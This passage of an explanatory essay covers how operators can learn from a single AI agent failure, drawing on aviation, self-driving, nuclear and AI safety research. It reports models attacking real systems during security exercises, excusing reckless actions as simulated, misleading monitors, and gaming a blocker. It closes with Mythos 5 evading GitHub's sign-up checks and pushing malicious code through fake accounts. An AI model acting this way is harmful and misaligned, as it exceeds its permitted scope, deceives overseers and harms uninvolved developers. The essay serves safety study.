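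Deciding when to stop counting can cause a similar error. Operators often review their logs as soon as something goes wrong, then divide one failure by the number of runs so far. For an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 500, the average estimate from this method is about six times too high, because early failures produce very high estimates.

Selection also makes a deletion weaker evidence that a safeguard is broken. Suppose all 1,000 companies use the same working safeguard, which lets through one deletion in a million runs. The chance of at least one deletion in their 500,000 runs is still 39%. An outsider who learns only that a deletion has happened somewhere, and would have heard about it whichever company it struck, should lower the odds that the safeguard works from 99 to 1 to about 39 to 1. A company that was watching a single run and saw a deletion in it would have been convinced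 that its safeguard was broken.

In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that people will tend to underestimate the rate of events that cause human extinction, because anyone alive to look back must have a past without one. They called this effect the anthropic shadow. Teruji Thomas disputes the argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Critics argue that a long survival is less likely when the danger is high, so it is still evidence that the danger is low, even though survivors could not have observed anything else. The dispute matters little for database accidents, because many people survive to report them, although a company bankrupted by its agent may never file a report.

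### Searching for a denominator

After an incident, a developer can search its old transcripts to find out how often similar things have happened. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security exercises in which it believed its models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, the company discovered that it had missed a set of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident.

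It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, with nothing else as severe.

The four incidents involved seven runs, because one incident consisted of four runs of the same exercise. Seven in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 69 million. The first search found six harmful runs in 141,000, or about 1 in 23,500, a rate nearly 3,000 times higher. This higher rate is closer to what an operator needs, since most of the 481 million transcripts came from situations in which this kind of accident could hardly happen. Even 1 in 23,500 may be too low for runs in which a model cannot reach its practice target, because it then has more reason to look elsewhere.

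The wide search is better evidence that Anthropic had not overlooked many other incidents. But finding the four known incidents again is only a weak test of how many the search missed, because a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four 1 time in 16. The reviewer was also a language model, and an agent's talk of a simulation can mislead such reviewers, as it misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

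After Mythos 5 targeted real software developers during a test in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute also scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). The transcripts contained nearly four million messages. The article gives no count of what the scan found.

The institute's test does have a clear denominator of 122 runs, spread across seven models. The institute identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them (8%). Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%, but the average describes none of the models well, because Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The rate is nearly 2,000 times the one from Anthropic's first search. That ratio doesn't measure relative danger, because the two organisations used different exercises and models, and "unsanctioned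 action" covers more than breaking into a stranger's system.

### The forecast after the first 737 MAX crash

Regulators sometimes have to estimate a risk from one accident while the product is still in use. In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor caused MCAS, flight-control software new to this model, to push the nose down repeatedly. On November 7, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to such a malfunction. On December 3, it estimated how many more crashes to expect if Boeing did not change the software.

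The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) gives the formula behind these forecasts:

fleet risk = expected number of malfunctions × probability that a malfunction ends in disaster × severity

This is the precursor formula with an added term for severity. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the FAA assumed that 1 flight crew in 100 would fail to respond properly, and forecast more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years in a fleet it expected to reach 4,800 aircraft. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* puts the forecast at 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths. The FAA's guideline was 0.02, and it must at least issue a safety order for anything higher.

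The FAA nevertheless allowed the aircraft to keep flying. In a worksheet that the House Transportation Committee (2020) published in a hearing record, the agency judged the risk low enough for flights to continue until Boeing had changed the software, which the agency expected by July 2019. The 15 crashes were spread over thousands of aircraft and three decades, whereas only a few hundred aircraft would be flying before the fix.

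The short-term risk, however, depended heavily on the assumption about flight crews. The rough figures below come from spreading the FAA's forecast evenly over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years each, then applying the resulting rate to 400 aircraft flying for eight months.

| Crews who fail to respond properly | Crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.03 |
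| 1 in 10 | 154 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 1.4 |

The FAA had little reason to rely on the figure of 1 in 100. The day before the crash, another crew had met the same malfunction on the same aircraft and landed safely, so one of the two crews known to have faced it had failed. With a Jeffreys prior, one failure in two gives an estimate of 50%. Other crews may have coped with malfunctions that nobody reported, but the estimate would fall to 1% only if there had been about 150 malfunctions and one crash. Boeing also knew, but did not tell the FAA, that one of its pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator test and had described the result as catastrophic.

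Nobody has published the FAA's reasons for choosing 1 in 100, and its managers declined to discuss the forecast with the National Academies' committee. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian how he had arrived at the same number in a different analysis. He asked several FAA pilots, got wildly different answers, and settled on an average that seemed reasonable. The National Academies found that the FAA varied uncertain inputs one at a time, if at all, and never accounted for the full range of uncertainty when it compared the risk with the guideline.

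In February 2019 the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, described the Lion Air 737 MAX crash to members of Congress as a "one-off". An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on March 10, bringing the deaths from the two crashes to 346. The FAA (2022) says it grounded the aircraft on March 13, after flight data and wreckage suggested a link between the accidents.

An FAA engineer had drafted a new analysis the day before. Sawt Beirut's *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*, citing an inspector general's review, reports that an FAA official took the analysis to imply a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. Under the December assumptions, that chance would have been about 0.7%. The December formula gives 25% only if about four crews in ten fail. FlightGlobal (2019) quotes the FAA saying that an analysis from March 12 supported the grounding.

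The FAA correctly concluded from the first crash that the software needed to change. It had far less evidence about how dangerous the aircraft would be until then, and the decision to keep them flying depended on that danger. Officials would have seen clearly that they were gambling if they had been shown the whole table instead of only its top row.

### Cruise's estimate of how often a crash would recur

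Cruise, a self-driving car company owned by General Motors, had to make a similar estimate in October 2023. A human driver had hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her forward, when it should have stayed where it was.

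Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes how the company estimated the chance of a recurrence. Cruise spent three weeks searching past driving data for comparable situations and simulating how the software would behave in them, rather than dividing one event by its total mileage. It concluded that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

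If all 950 affected cars drove 100 miles a day, that would mean one such collision every three and a half months to three years. This range is much narrower than one event could provide because it also draws on simulations. The report does not explain how Cruise decided which situations were comparable or how it turned the results into a rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the true rate is likely to fall within the range.

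The estimate also covers only this fault, not other ways the software might misjudge a collision. An operator deciding whether to put the cars back on the road would want to know about those too. Cruise called the crash a "singular incident", but it paused its driverless fleet despite the low estimate, citing the need for public trust and a decision by California's Department of Motor Vehicles. It also changed the software so that a car would stay still in the same situation.

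### Nuclear accidents after Fukushima

Analysts had decades of reactor operation to draw on when the Fukushima accident happened in March 2011, but they still disagreed about how much it should change their estimates. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) applied four statistical models to the same ten accidents, each involving at least a partial meltdown. It counted the three damaged reactors at Fukushima as one accident. The table gives the chance of a meltdown per reactor per year.

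| Assumption about the rate | Before Fukushima | After Fukushima | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,500 | 8% higher |
| Constant, with a prior from an engineering study | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,300 | 8% higher |
| Improving steadily | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 | 3.3 times as high |
| Drifting, so that recent years count most | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 510 | 44 times as high |

Assuming a constant rate gives equal weight to every reactor-year since the 1950s. Fukushima became the tenth accident on the list, so it raised the estimate by about a tenth, minus a little for the extra year of operation. The prior, equivalent to one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, hardly affected the size of the increase. A different prior, equivalent to one accident in 3,500 reactor-years, produced an increase of 7%.

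Most of the meltdowns happened when reactors were new and few, which suggests that safety has improved. A model that allows for this improvement treats the old accidents as mostly irrelevant to modern plants, so a new accident is more surprising. The drifting model goes further and discounts all past experience by about 19% a year, so an accident from ten years earlier counts only 13% as much as a new one. By 2011 the world had gone more than two decades without a meltdown, so Fukushima dominated the estimate.

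Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer the drifting model because a statistical test rejected the assumption that the accidents were independent. They also argue that Fukushima exposed problems that other plants probably shared. Researchers had documented the danger of large tsunamis in the area by the 1980s, but the plant's operator ignored their findings and a weak regulator allowed it to. This is a reasonable argument for a large increase in the estimated risk. It resembles the test of the safeguard, because the accident was evidence against a general belief that operators and regulators were controlling known hazards.

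The size of the increase is harder to believe, because with 433 reactors, a rate of 1 in 510 would mean a meltdown somewhere about every 14 months. The working paper's abstract describes the increase as tenfold, but its results give 44-fold. The abstract of a later version, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?* (2014), states only that the drifting model gave a greater increase than the others.

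Analysts can also disagree about what to count. Two months after Fukushima, Benjamin Dessus and Bernard Laponche argued in a French newspaper that a nuclear accident in Europe within 30 years was a certainty. They counted Chernobyl as one accident and Fukushima as three, divided the total by 14,000 reactor-years, and multiplied by 143 European reactors and 30 years to get 1.22. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque object that no probability can exceed 1. The figure is an expected number of accidents, and it corresponds to about a 70% chance of at least one. Counting Fukushima as one accident lowers that chance to 46%.

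Engineering studies estimate a much lower risk of nuclear accidents than the historical record suggests. For a world with 400 reactors, *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) compares a rate of one major accident every 25 years, based on past events, with one every 2,500 years, based on engineering models. When two respectable sources for a prior differ by a factor of 100, analysts have to justify their choice or find a method that depends less on the prior.

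### Conservative Bayesian inference

Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop and their colleagues have developed such a method for safety-critical software. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to self-driving cars and argues that people can easily misuse ordinary Bayesian inference accidentally. A convenient curve such as the beta distribution assigns a probability to every possible rate, but few engineers have evidence for all those probabilities.

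In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the engineers state only the beliefs they can defend. They then consider every prior consistent with those beliefs and report the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose the database operators are 90% sure that their agent's deletion rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and certain that it is no lower than 1 in a million. They want to know how confident they can be that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. After 500 runs without a deletion, any prior consistent with these beliefs gives at least 93% confidence. If one of the 500 runs deletes a table, that minimum falls to 1%.

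This worst prior places 90% of the probability on a rate of exactly 1 in a million, at which a deletion in 500 runs would be very unlikely, and the other 10% on 1 in 500, the rate that best fits the record. The deletion therefore all but rules out the lower rate. The operators would need about 6,400 further runs without a deletion to get back to 90% confidence.

Hardly anyone would hold that prior as a real opinion, and the method doesn't require them to. The prior shows how little the operators' stated beliefs guarantee. Those beliefs also allow a prior that places the 90% on 1 in 10,000, which would have given a confidence of 54% after the deletion. An ordinary Bayesian analysis would have produced one of the many answers in between, or a more favourable one, possibly with no mention of the rest.

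The method still relies on judgement, because the operators have to supply the 90% and the lower limit. After a failure, raising the limit from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 lifts the final confidence from 1% to 11%. With no lower limit, the confidence falls to zero, because the worst prior then puts 90% on the agent being perfect, which a single deletion disproves.

All these calculations also assume that the runs are independent. Salako and Zhao's *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the conservative approach to cases where engineers doubt this assumption and the system has not yet failed in testing. The database operators have good reason to doubt it. If their 500 runs consisted of 100 nearly identical migrations for each of five customers, they would have learned a lot about five databases but much less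 about how the agent would handle a sixth.

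## Turning one failure into a changed policy

Once the operators have some idea of what went wrong, they have to change what the agent does. The narrowest change stops it from repeating one action in one situation, and the widest trains it on situations nobody has met yet. A wider change can prevent more failures, but it needs more information than one episode contains, so the operators have to get the rest by watching the agent, running simulations or using their own judgement.

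### Why one large penalty is not enough

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a large enough penalty would teach agents to avoid catastrophes in Atari video games. In Pong, a catastrophe was defined as the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen, and the penalty was larger than the total reward the agent could get in a game. The agent learned to stay away most of the time, but it never stopped going back.

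The cause was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new material. An agent that avoids the danger zone stops receiving the penalty, but it keeps adjusting the same network to play better. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic move drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. When that probability was high, the agent would soon make the catastrophic move again, receive the penalty and relearn to avoid the move.

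The researchers checked this explanation by switching off learning in a trained agent. They also varied whether the agent sampled each move according to its probability or always made the most likely one. The table gives the number of catastrophic moves the agent attempted per game.

| | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Moves drawn at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the likeliest move | 0.079 | 0 |

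The rate reached zero only when the agent had stopped both learning and choosing at random. Language models normally sample their words randomly, so even without further training, a model may keep some chance of repeating a mistake. Developers usually keep training their models, and any later round can weaken what the model learned from the mistake.

A large penalty can also make an agent too cautious to do its task. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) gave agents 10 points for reaching a goal and took away 1,000 for stepping in lava. Agents trained with a standard learning algorithm learned not to move in most runs.

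### Blocking the same action in the same situation

A *shield* blocks actions known or predicted to be catastrophic. It is separate from the network that learns, so further training can't erase it.

Shperberg and colleagues built a simple shield called ShieldPPO. It keeps a table of every pair of situation and action that has caused a catastrophe. Before each move, it sets the probability of any action listed for the current situation to zero and scales up the others. Each catastrophe adds a row to the table, so the agent never repeats that exact mistake.

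ShieldPPO was tested on a grid that an agent had to cross without stepping in lava. Most episodes had no lava. In the rest, it appeared in one of a vast number of arrangements, a few common and most extremely rare. The agent could not see the lava, only a code for the arrangement, so what it learned from one common arrangement did not help in another. ShieldPPO was the only method that reliably learned the best route. Every other algorithm, including several designed for safety, repeated at least one mistake within 200 episodes. One of the safety algorithms made fewer mistakes overall, but only because it hardly moved.

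Agents can also share a table. Ten agents that shared one learned the best route about ten times as fast as ten agents with separate tables, and made fewer mistakes as a group. If a hundred companies ran the same migration agent, sharing what it learned from a deletion at one company could in principle keep it from repeating the mistake at the other ninety-nine.

The method works only if the same situation comes up again. A language-model agent's situation is its whole transcript, which will almost never recur word for word, so a row recording the deletion would probably never block anything. The operators could describe the situation more loosely and block any command that deletes a table at the live database's address. That rule would cover many more cases, but only because a person had decided which details mattered. It would also stop working if the database's address changed.

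ShieldPPO also needs a label for which action was the mistake. The researchers supplied this label in the experiment, but the mistake may be hard to identify after a real accident. Blocking the agent's last action doesn't help if every available path already led to a bad outcome by then. Shperberg and colleagues suggest running a simulator backwards to find the last point at which the agent could still have avoided the accident, or having human investigators identify the mistake.

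### Training a blocker

A blocker trained on examples can stop actions that those examples did not include. In the Atari experiments, a person watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours and blocked every catastrophic move. Saunders and colleagues then trained an image-recognition network to imitate those decisions, set it to block uncertain cases, and used it in place of the person.

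In Pong and Space Invaders, the blocker prevented every catastrophe. The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with, including one that the researchers had rewarded for entering the danger zone.

The blocker did worse in Road Runner, in which the player flees from a coyote. The agent could repeat the first level by dying at the right moment, and it scored more there than it could on the second. The blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and let the coyote catch it there, and the blocker presumably failed to recognise such an unusual position. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no blocker. An agent that can gain from a blocked action will in effect search for gaps in the blocker. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training examples,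 which cut the death rate by a factor of 20 but not to zero.

Even a simple blocker needs many examples, and they take longer to collect when the agent is already safer. For Pong, the person labelled 120 catastrophic moves. The untrained agent attempted about one every 166 observations, and each observation took 0.8 seconds to label, so the work took about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a catastrophic move only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would take 110 days.

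Newer blockers avoid some of this labour by applying written rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an automatic mode that checks each proposed action against such rules and tells the agent why when it blocks one. Anthropic later tested this blocker on the transcripts of the security exercises that had reached real systems. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the internal research model's.

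In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a refusal, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was refused again. The figure for the internal model may have been low because the blocker's rules bar it from interfering with security exercises, and that run looked like an ordinary exercise. The migration agent could cause the same problem, because deleting tables is a normal part of its work.

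### Searching for failures like the first

Investigators can also use one failure to decide where to look for others. *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, 2021) describes a way to find similar failures in simulation and correct the policy only where it goes wrong.

The method first turns a safety rule into a score that drops below zero when the agent breaks the rule. For a simulated lunar lander, the rule might forbid a steep tilt close to the ground. *Bayesian optimisation* then chooses the conditions for each test run, such as the agent's starting position or speed. After each run, it estimates the score for all the untested conditions and picks those that look most likely to produce the lowest score so far. When it finds a failure, it excludes the surrounding conditions so that the next failure will be different. With 200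 runs per search, the method found between about 40 and 175 failures in policies that had already learned to earn high rewards.

To correct a failure, the researchers find the first moment the agent breaks the rule and go back to the states just before it. They train a small separate policy to reach a safe result from there. Then they adjust the original policy towards the small one in those states, limiting how much each update can change it.

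The table shows how many failures each kind of training left in three of the test problems.

| Training | Balancing a pole | Walking robot | Lunar lander |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, with a penalty for breaking the rule | 179 | 45 | 42 |
| From scratch, on the failures alone | 52 | 145 | 18 |
| From scratch, on ordinary runs plus the failures | 0 | 41 | 5 |
| Local correction of the original policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

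A walking robot trained only on the failures had more than three times as many failures as one given general training, because its policy never learned to walk well in ordinary conditions. Operators who retrain an agent only on its one accident run the same risk. For a fourth problem, a pendulum, the paper's text reports no failures after local correction, but its results table lists 89.

Failures may still exist even if the search finds no more. The method also needs a simulator and a score that changes smoothly. Whether the migration agent deleted a live table is a yes-or-no fact, so it can't guide the search toward failures. The operators would need to measure how close each run came to deleting one, such as by counting the working barriers left.

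*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) corrects a trained policy using recorded runs and no simulator. It uses a set of safe runs and a smaller set of unsafe ones. At each step of a run, it compares the recorded action with the one the current policy would have taken. It then trains the policy to prefer the recorded action if the run was safe, or the policy's own action if the run was unsafe.

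The training rule comes from *direct preference optimisation*, a common way to train language models on people's choices between two answers. For a preferred action a⁺ and a rejected action a⁻, it minimises

−log σ(β × [log(π(a⁺) / π₀(a⁺)) − log(π(a⁻) / π₀(a⁻))])

π is the probability under the new policy and π₀ the probability under the original. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly preferences count. The quantity falls when the new policy makes the preferred action relatively more likely than the original policy did. Verma and colleagues add a term that rewards imitating the safe runs, and performance collapsed when they removed it.

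On simulated robots, PREFINE reduced rule violations and catastrophic failures by 60% to 92% while largely keeping the original policy's performance. PREFINE calls the policy's suggestions counterfactuals, but in a looser sense than a rerun with the same noise, and it does not check whether the suggested action would have been safer. By the paper's own measure, safety labels were still contradictory in about 38% of comparisons for one robot and 62% for another late in the recorded part of training.

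Errors like these can average out over many runs, but may not when there is only one unsafe run. PREFINE pushes the policy away from every action in an unsafe run, so training on only the run with the deletion would discourage the agent from reading the list of tables as well as from deleting one.

### Written lessons

Operators who use another company's language model usually can't retrain it, but they can add text to its prompt. *Reflexion* (2023) popularised the idea. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a short account of what went wrong and reads it before trying again. On household tasks in a text game, Reflexion agents beat strong alternatives by 22 percentage points after 12 rounds.

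Later systems apply lessons to new tasks. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had an agent judge its own runs, write general lessons from both successes and failures, and look up the most relevant ones before each new task. This raised the success rate on WebArena, a test of website tasks, by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points, depending on the model. On the shopping tasks, adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised the success rate from 46.5% to 49.7%. The success rate of an older system that stores successful routines fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when it was given failures too. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) also found that failed runs add useful guidance, depending on how the agent interprets them.

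A lesson about a failure can do harm when that failure isn't happening. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping agent whose memory included rules for recovering from bad searches. It found a suitable product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything. When the researchers deleted the lessons about failures from that system's memory, its average score on new shopping tasks rose from 0.335 to 0.391.

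The system Sentry hides its stored lessons from the agent until it detects a matching failure, then shows at most five. It stores a new lesson only if the agent recovers. The table compares several systems on the same shopping tasks.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| No memory | 0.186 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.250 |
| Reflexion | 0.295 |
| ACE, which keeps a growing list of advice in view | 0.335 |
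| Sentry | 0.495 |
| ACE and Sentry together | 0.555 |

Sentry suits failures that an agent can recover from, such as repeating the same actions. It would do little about a deleted table, because the table would be gone before Sentry detected the failure. If the agent couldn't recover, Sentry would store no lesson. These tests also measured how many tasks the agents completed, so they are only indirect evidence about preventing rare disasters.

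The quality of a written lesson depends on how well the failure was diagnosed. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a failure at step 15 may come from a decision at step 3, and recommends linking every lesson to the run that produced it so people can check it later. Without that link, a wrong lesson can be hard to remove. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how an agent follows a bad rule, records what it did, and later derives the same rule from the record. Deleting the original rule doesn't break this cycle. Their evidence is a statistical association between old and new rules, which doesn't prove that the old rules caused the new ones.

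One proposal is to keep the transcripts, write fresh guidance for each task, and then discard the guidance. This gave the best success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and test. On the household tasks, one system that stores general rules raised one model's success rate from 73% to 97% but cut another's from 29% to 7%.

Summarising an agent's memory can also lose important lessons. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), which describes a system in IBM's products, reports that condensing memory into a checklist discards most of its value, because that value lies in one-off lessons about particular situations. A lesson from a single catastrophe would be one of these, so a system that kept only advice supported by many runs would probably drop it.

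A near miss can also teach an agent to bypass safeguards. Suppose a permission check had stopped the migration agent from deleting the table. An agent that treats every obstacle as a failure might write, "Deletion refused. Use the administrator account next time." To prevent this, *SafeCoEvo* (2026) includes instructions that forbid lessons about getting around a safety mechanism. The instructions also distinguish safety refusals from ordinary problems such as timeouts, for which trying another method is fine.

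An agent may not follow even a correct lesson. In the replays of Mythos 5, reminders seemed to lose much of their effect within a few turns, so a lesson that an agent reads at the start of a long task may do little by the time it matters.

### Turning one example into a thousand

Anyone who can retrain a model, or a filter that guards it, can make up for a shortage of examples by generating more. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers. The researchers took one successful example of each of six kinds of attack. A language model summarised how each attack worked, then wrote 1,000 variations of it aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers used these variations to train a filter that screens prompts before they reach the model.

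The filter cut the success rate of new attacks of the kinds it was trained on by a factor of more than 240. It was also tested on altered versions it had not seen. For example, after training on requests in a simple letter-substitution code, it was tested on requests in Morse code. The success rate of the altered attacks fell by a factor of more than 15. The filter barely increased refusals of harmless requests. Generating more variations helped a great deal, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.

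The same approach might work for the deletion. A language model could write a thousand migrations in which the live database and the test copy have confusingly similar names, and the operators could train the agent to check before acting. But every one of these migrations would assume that the similar names caused the deletion. If the real cause was a configuration file with the addresses swapped, the agent would learn to read names carefully and still connect to the wrong database. Peng and colleagues had an easier problem because the text of a jailbreak contains the attack, while the log of an accident may not contain its cause.

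### What a single training example can do

Sometimes one example is enough, even without variations. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model for math on a single problem. With one of the problems they tried, the model's score on 500 standard test problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems. The score kept improving long after the model could solve the training problem nearly every time.

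Training on a single problem seems mostly to have brought out abilities the model already had, since one problem can't have taught it much mathematics. Another problem that worked well concerned the pressure of wind on a sail. Before training, the model could already do every step up to the last, a cube root, and it often got that right too. The answer key was even slightly wrong, giving 12.8 instead of about 12.7. Many other problems worked nearly as well, though with some of them, much of the gain may have come from teaching the model to present its answers in the expected format. Encouraging more varied answers, with no reward for correct ones, raised the score by 27 points.

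*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a problem designed for the purpose worked better than any existing one. If the same holds for safety, training on a task designed around the lesson of an accident might work better than training on the accident itself.

It is uncertain whether this holds for agents, because these results are about mathematics. A single example may work well if a model already knows how to behave but does so unreliably. It is less likely to work if the model lacks the ability, and in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, problems the model could hardly ever solve gave the weakest results. The model also attempted its one problem 1,024 times at every training step, and a program marked each answer. To copy this, the operators would have to rebuild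 the deletion as a practice task that an agent could repeat millions of times without harming a real database.

### Rewarding a model for stopping

Anthropic has published a comparison more directly relevant to agent accidents. After its models attacked real systems during security exercises, Anthropic investigated what in their training might have caused *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify continuing.

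It found no single cause. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying the setting was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in a group of computer tasks, some of which a fault had made unsolvable. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of them. But the behaviour became less common as training went on, so training did not seem to consistently reward it.

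The company also has training tasks meant to teach a model its limits. In one kind, engineers add a legitimate obstacle that makes an ordinary task impossible. The model earns a reward only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle.

Anthropic had early versions of a few such tasks when it trained Mythos 5, but doubted their quality. There was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy and little evidence that they helped. Anthropic trained one version of the model with the tasks and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

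After the incidents, the company returned to a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the partly trained model, and trained a new branch with a larger and more varied set of these tasks. It then scored the models for biased reasoning in simulated scenarios on a scale from 1 (best) to 10.

| Model | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint midway through training | 5.2 | 6 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |
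| Branch with more alignment tasks | 2.8 | 2 |

The released model had also improved since the checkpoint, so the extra tasks account for at most 1.3 points of the branch's 2.4-point improvement. They may account for less, because the released model's training penalised unnecessary questions to the user, which might itself encourage a model to press on instead of checking. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving them out was a mistake, and no longer thinks the tasks were particularly responsible for the laziness.

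The result suggests that developers can reduce this kind of failure without training on the incident itself, since a task with a deliberate obstacle doesn't have to involve hacking. They may miss the chance, though, because before the incidents the benefit looked like noise in the test scores, while employees noticed the downside whenever they used the model.

### Training against an adversary

In 2016 Paul Christiano described a theoretical model in which an agent learns to avoid catastrophes before its first real episode. The model relies on an *oracle*, a judge who can recognise whether any transcript, real or invented, is catastrophic. A transcript counts as catastrophic only if the agent makes a catastrophically bad decision in a situation that people could reasonably expect it to handle. Because the oracle judges the decision, it could label the migration agent's deletion catastrophic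 even though the backup worked. The oracle can't help during a real episode because nobody has time to review each action.

With unlimited time, developers could run the agent in every possible environment, show each transcript to the oracle, and train the agent against any catastrophe they found, repeating this until none remained. The process must eventually finish if the agent is a competent learner, but there are far too many possible environments to search.

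Christiano's more practical version replaces the full search with an *adversary*, a second AI system that invents situations. The adversary earns +1 when the agent behaves catastrophically and −1 when it doesn't. Each catastrophe is added to the agent's training data with a reward of −1, and the adversary tries again. The agent moves on to a real episode only after the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row.

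For the migration agent, the adversary might start with similar database names, then try an outdated instruction file, then swap two addresses. It is rewarded for anything that makes the agent fail, so its attempts don't all have to follow one diagnosis, as the thousand variations on a jailbreak do.

The guarantee is only as good as the adversary. Even if the adversary fails in 1,000 independent attempts, it could still have about a 0.3% chance of succeeding on the next one, because an adversary with that success rate would fail 1,000 times in a row about 5% of the time. The agent may also face a real situation that the adversary would never invent. Christiano thought that this kind of training had serious problems and would not be enough by itself.

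The model also assumes that some policy can avoid catastrophe whatever happens. No policy could do this if the oracle judged only outcomes, because someone else in the environment could always delete the table. The oracle therefore has to take into account what the agent could reasonably have foreseen. If the agent is very capable, the oracle also has to recognise catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human reviewer. Christiano proposed using a team of people and AI systems for this.

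A single deletion provides one clear example for the oracle and a starting point for the adversary. It isn't enough for the oracle to determine whether deleting a live table would still be catastrophic if a customer had asked for it or if the table were empty, or for the adversary to determine which other situations are realistic enough to test. People who know the databases have to supply those answers and build a practice system in which the agent can fail safely.

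## Testing whether a lesson holds outside the episode

A policy change depends on a diagnosis of what went wrong, and a diagnosis drawn from one episode may apply only to that episode. Operators can test whether it holds more widely by changing one feature of the episode at a time, then trying different settings, and then running the same tests on other models.

Suppose replays with a distinctive database name have shown that similar names contributed to the migration agent's mistake. The operators could next ask the agent to tidy a file store containing two folders with similar names. If it deletes files from the wrong folder, its weakness extends beyond databases. They could then give both tasks to another model. If that model makes neither mistake, switching models may be easier than renaming everything the agent works with.

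The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran similar tests after Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in July 2026. Anthropic ran comparable tests based on its own incidents and those of other organisations.

### The attack on a software project

AISI intended its 122 runs to compare two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which agents practise breaking into computers. According to its *Incident Report*, published that August, AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking so it could measure the most the models could do.

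On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour. Staff reviewed the transcripts and found that Mythos 5 had taken 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%).

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the most serious case. After trying the permitted methods without success, Mythos 5 concluded that its target downloaded software from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and looked for a project it could tamper with. It chose one maintained by a developer uninvolved in the exercise. It got around GitHub's sign-up checks, submitted a malicious *pull request* (a proposed change to the code), and used fake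 accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

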